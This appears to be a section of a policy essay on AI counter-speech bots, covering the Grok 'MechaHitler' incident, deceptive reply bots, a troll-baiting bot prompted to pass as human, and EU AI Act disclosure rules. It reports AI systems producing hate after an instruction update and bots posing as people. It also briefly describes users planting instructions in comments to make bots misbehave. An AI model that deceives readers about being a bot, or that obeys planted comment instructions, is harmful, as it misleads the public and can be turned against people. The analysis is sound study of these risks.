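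Bots can also crowd out replies written by people. At the Polish bot's five cents per reply, $1,000 buys 20,000 replies. People taking eight minutes per reply would need about 2,700 hours to write that many. If ten people answer a hateful comment and bots add 40 replies, someone who reads five at random will see, on average, only one by a person. Obermaier and colleagues borrow the phrase "censorship by noise" for this crowding out, but they stress that there is very little evidence about what AI counter-speech would do at scale.

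Something similar has happened on a small scale. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* describes bots that were answering posts on the social network Bluesky with polite disagreement in late 2024, apparently to goad users into arguing. Their purpose was unclear, though one observer suspected that a developer was testing software to rent out. The bots were civil and on topic, so a rule against abusive language wouldn't have stopped them, and each reply might have looked harmless to a moderator who saw only that one.

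The obvious safeguard is to limit automated replies, for example to one per comment and a few per thread. Rieger and Haim discuss daily caps as one way for platforms to slow users down. A charity can cap its own bot, but if 20 charities each send one reply to the same comment, the commenter still gets 20 replies. Only the platform can enforce a shared limit, which requires it to recognise the bots.

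### Bots that post hate themselves

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised later that week. In its statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and said it had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

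Israel National News reported that the Grok update included instructions to reply "just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to produce unethical opinions in order to engage users. Grok wasn't a counter-speech bot, but such a bot could fail in the same way, because it constantly reads hateful posts and its developers may well tell it to sound human and match the tone of the conversation.

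xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, testing the model alone wouldn't have revealed it, and developers need to test the whole system again after every change to its instructions. They also need a way to stop it quickly. A bot that posts once a minute sends 960 replies in 16 hours.

While still removing the posts, xAI said that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). A filter on outgoing replies is a sensible precaution, but it would make the same errors as other detectors, so it could block good counter-narratives.

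In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a bot on 134.5 million posts from a 4chan board known for racism and sexism, then let it talk to the site's users. The bot repeated the toxic material it had learned from, as Mellor (2022) reported in *Fortune*. Kilcher chose that material on purpose, but a developer who trained a bot on real replies to hate could get a milder version of the same result, because many of those replies are hostile.

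People may also try to make a bot misbehave by putting instructions to it in a comment, then sharing a screenshot if it follows them. Developers can tell the model to treat every comment as material to answer and never as an instruction, but this doesn't always work. A bot limited to replies its operators have already approved is much safer, though its answers will fit less well.

### Wasting an abuser's time

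In October 2026, Marcus Hutchins, a British security expert known for helping to stop the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, described a bot that argues with people who harass him. When someone left a mean comment under one of his posts, he read the account's history. If the person looked like a serial harasser, he put the account on a watchlist, and a language model on his own computer answered its later replies. In the prompt, he told the model it was "a calm, confident human being" whose job was to annoy the troll and keep them engaged.

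Hutchins tested the bot for three days, according to Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026). One user reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it, and made their account private after Hutchins revealed that it was a bot. Hutchins argues that ignoring or blocking a harasser leaves them free to target people whom the abuse hurts more.

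The bot is counter-speech by Cepollaro and colleagues' definition, because Hutchins intends to prevent harm. It fits the Dangerous Speech Project's definition less well, because it succeeds if the harasser keeps talking, whatever either of them says. It isn't a counter-narrative, since it is meant to annoy and doesn't have to inform anyone. It is more like a tarpit, a computer that security specialists set up to hold an attacker's connection open and waste the attacker's time.

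A tarpit protects others only if the attacker's time is limited. If a harasser always spends an hour a day on abuse, 20 minutes with the bot leaves 40 minutes for everyone else. But if arguing with the bot keeps them online for 80 minutes, everyone else still gets an hour of abuse. Hutchins showed that the bot could hold someone's attention, but the evidence was three days of anecdotes, which can't establish that anyone else received less abuse.

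Checking each account by hand makes the bot less likely to target someone harmless. But the bot replies to everything a listed account posts, so someone who asks a sincere question or tries to apologise may get another taunt. If the exchange is public, bystanders also see it.

The design is also easy to use against people who haven't harassed anyone. The Bluesky bots targeted such users in much the same way. Someone could add journalists or activists to the watchlist and waste their time just as effectively, without needing a classifier to find them.

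### The rules on disclosure and automation

Hutchins's prompt told the model to act as a human being, which conflicts with the direction of European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it's obvious. An organisation that builds a bot for its own use and runs it under its own name counts as a provider.

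The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks as an example of the systems covered. They also cover one-time exchanges and exchanges a person didn't start, so a single uninvited reply is probably covered too. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

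A second part of Article 50 covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses AI to write such text must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty would probably cover a counter-narrative about migrants' employment, but not a reply like "Please be kind". The table shows how the two duties seem to apply to different kinds of reply.

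| Kind of reply | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Fixed text that a simple keyword rule sends | Probably not required, because no AI is involved |
| AI-written text that a bot posts | Required |
| AI-written text that a person could have stopped but didn't properly review | Required |
| AI draft that a charity worker fact-checks and sends, with the charity taking responsibility | Not required |
| AI draft that someone reviews and sends in a purely personal capacity | Not required |
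| AI-written text from a system built and used only for scientific research | Probably not required |

The Commission expects the review for the public-interest text exemption to include at least a fact-check, so reading a draft only for tone is not sufficient. It also wants the public to be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. This could be awkward for NGO operators who use fake profiles for their safety, although naming the organisation instead of the individual should be enough.

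A notice in the bot's profile, like the Polish one, may not satisfy the rule, because the Commission doesn't accept notices that people can easily miss. A short label in the reply itself would be safer. A bot must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. The Commission also says that AI agents should disclose whom they act for, which would help readers judge a reply from a political party or a government.

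It's less clear how the Act applies to a hobby project like Hutchins's. The personal use exemption covers people who use an AI system but not those who provide one, and he may be both. The research exemption could cover an experiment like Zurich's, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply. The strongest objections to that study would therefore come from ethics committees and Reddit.

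The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, but it delayed only one of the duties in Article 50, the duty to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. The delay applied to systems already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026.

The Digital Services Act is mainly about what platforms do with other people's posts. Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to society, including some from lawful content, allow independent audits, and give researchers access to data. Platforms that sign a code of conduct linked to the Act should process at least half of reported hate speech within 24 hours. None of this requires a platform to reply to hate speech, but if a very large platform ran its own reply bot, auditors and researchers would have a legal route to examine it.

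Platforms' rules can be stricter than the law. Lee said Reddit's user agreement and rules prohibited the Zurich experiment. Separately, r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI content and automated accounts. A bot on Reddit therefore has to follow both the company's rules and those of each forum it enters. Before Twitter became X, its automation rules barred automated replies based on keyword searches alone. A bot that replies to strangers because a classifier flagged their posts does much the same thing, so its operator should get permission from X before launching it.

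### Whether disclosure weakens a reply

Disclosing that AI wrote a reply probably makes it less effective. Rieger and Haim cite a series of experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) with 809 participants, who were more willing to engage with AI counter-speech when they didn't know that AI had written it. Trust seemed to explain the difference. Obermaier and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which people rated AI-written text as less empathetic than human text. Neither finding comes from people who had just posted hate, and the one field experiment with a disclosed bot, in Poland, had a better result than the one with hidden language-model accounts. The size of the effect in real threads is therefore unknown.

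An operator might be tempted to hide that a bot writes the replies in order to keep the extra effect. Suppose hiding this adds 0.3 units of benefit per reply, or 300 units over 1,000 replies. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding is worthwhile only if exposure would do less than 3,000 units of harm. Much of that harm would fall on unrelated human counter-speakers, whom readers would start to doubt. An operator who counts only their own losses will therefore hide bots too often.

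A reply such as "Plenty of us here get on fine with Northlanders" influences readers because they think a neighbour wrote it. If a bot wrote it, the reply gives them false evidence about what their neighbours think, and the influence it loses when readers are told about the bot came from deceiving them. Replies that cite employment figures don't have this problem, because the figures are just as true when a bot posts them.

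This supports a division of labour that Obermaier and colleagues suggest, in which AI helps with logical arguments and patient correction while people express empathy and solidarity. But Wu's participants engaged more with empathetic messages than with factual ones, so disclosed bots would be left writing the kind of reply that seems to attract less engagement.

There is little evidence on how well replies work under these rules. Most of the field experiments used accounts that passed for ordinary people, so their results may not apply to a labelled bot.

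### Platforms and governments that argue with users

A labelled bot can still be objectionable if the wrong organisation runs it. The philosophers who want the state to answer hate speech mostly want it to address the public, but a government bot would single out individuals and show each of them that the state had read and classified their post. Some people would stop discussing immigration at all, including those who had nothing hateful to say. The government could also keep arguing indefinitely, while citizens have to reply in their spare time.

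A platform has a different advantage because it controls the debate it takes part in. It can put its reply at the top of every thread and hide the responses to it. Grok's 16-hour update shows how fast a company can change what its bot tells people. A platform that uses a bot to oppose racism this year could instruct it to defend the owner's politics next year, and users might not notice a subtle change.

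Platforms already delete posts, and an automated reply can fairly be defended when it replaces a deletion, because a reply with reasons is milder and easier to contest. This defence doesn't justify answering thousands of lawful comments that the platform would otherwise have left alone.

Rieger and Haim want public rules on when, how and by whom organisations may use AI for counter-speech. At a minimum, they would require operators to disclose AI authorship and to treat social groups equally. Equal treatment is hard to achieve because a bot that depends on a biased detector will send corrective replies to speakers of some dialects more often than others. A government could avoid some of these problems by funding independent groups and letting them choose which comments to answer, though the groups might still avoid criticising the government that funds them.

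European law also lets governments hide some bots. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. The Commission gives undercover AI agents as an example and doesn't limit the exception to the police. In countries where some hate speech is a crime, a government could try to present a hidden reply bot as crime prevention. Courts might reject that argument, but legislators could rule it out in advance by limiting the exception to investigations of particular suspects.
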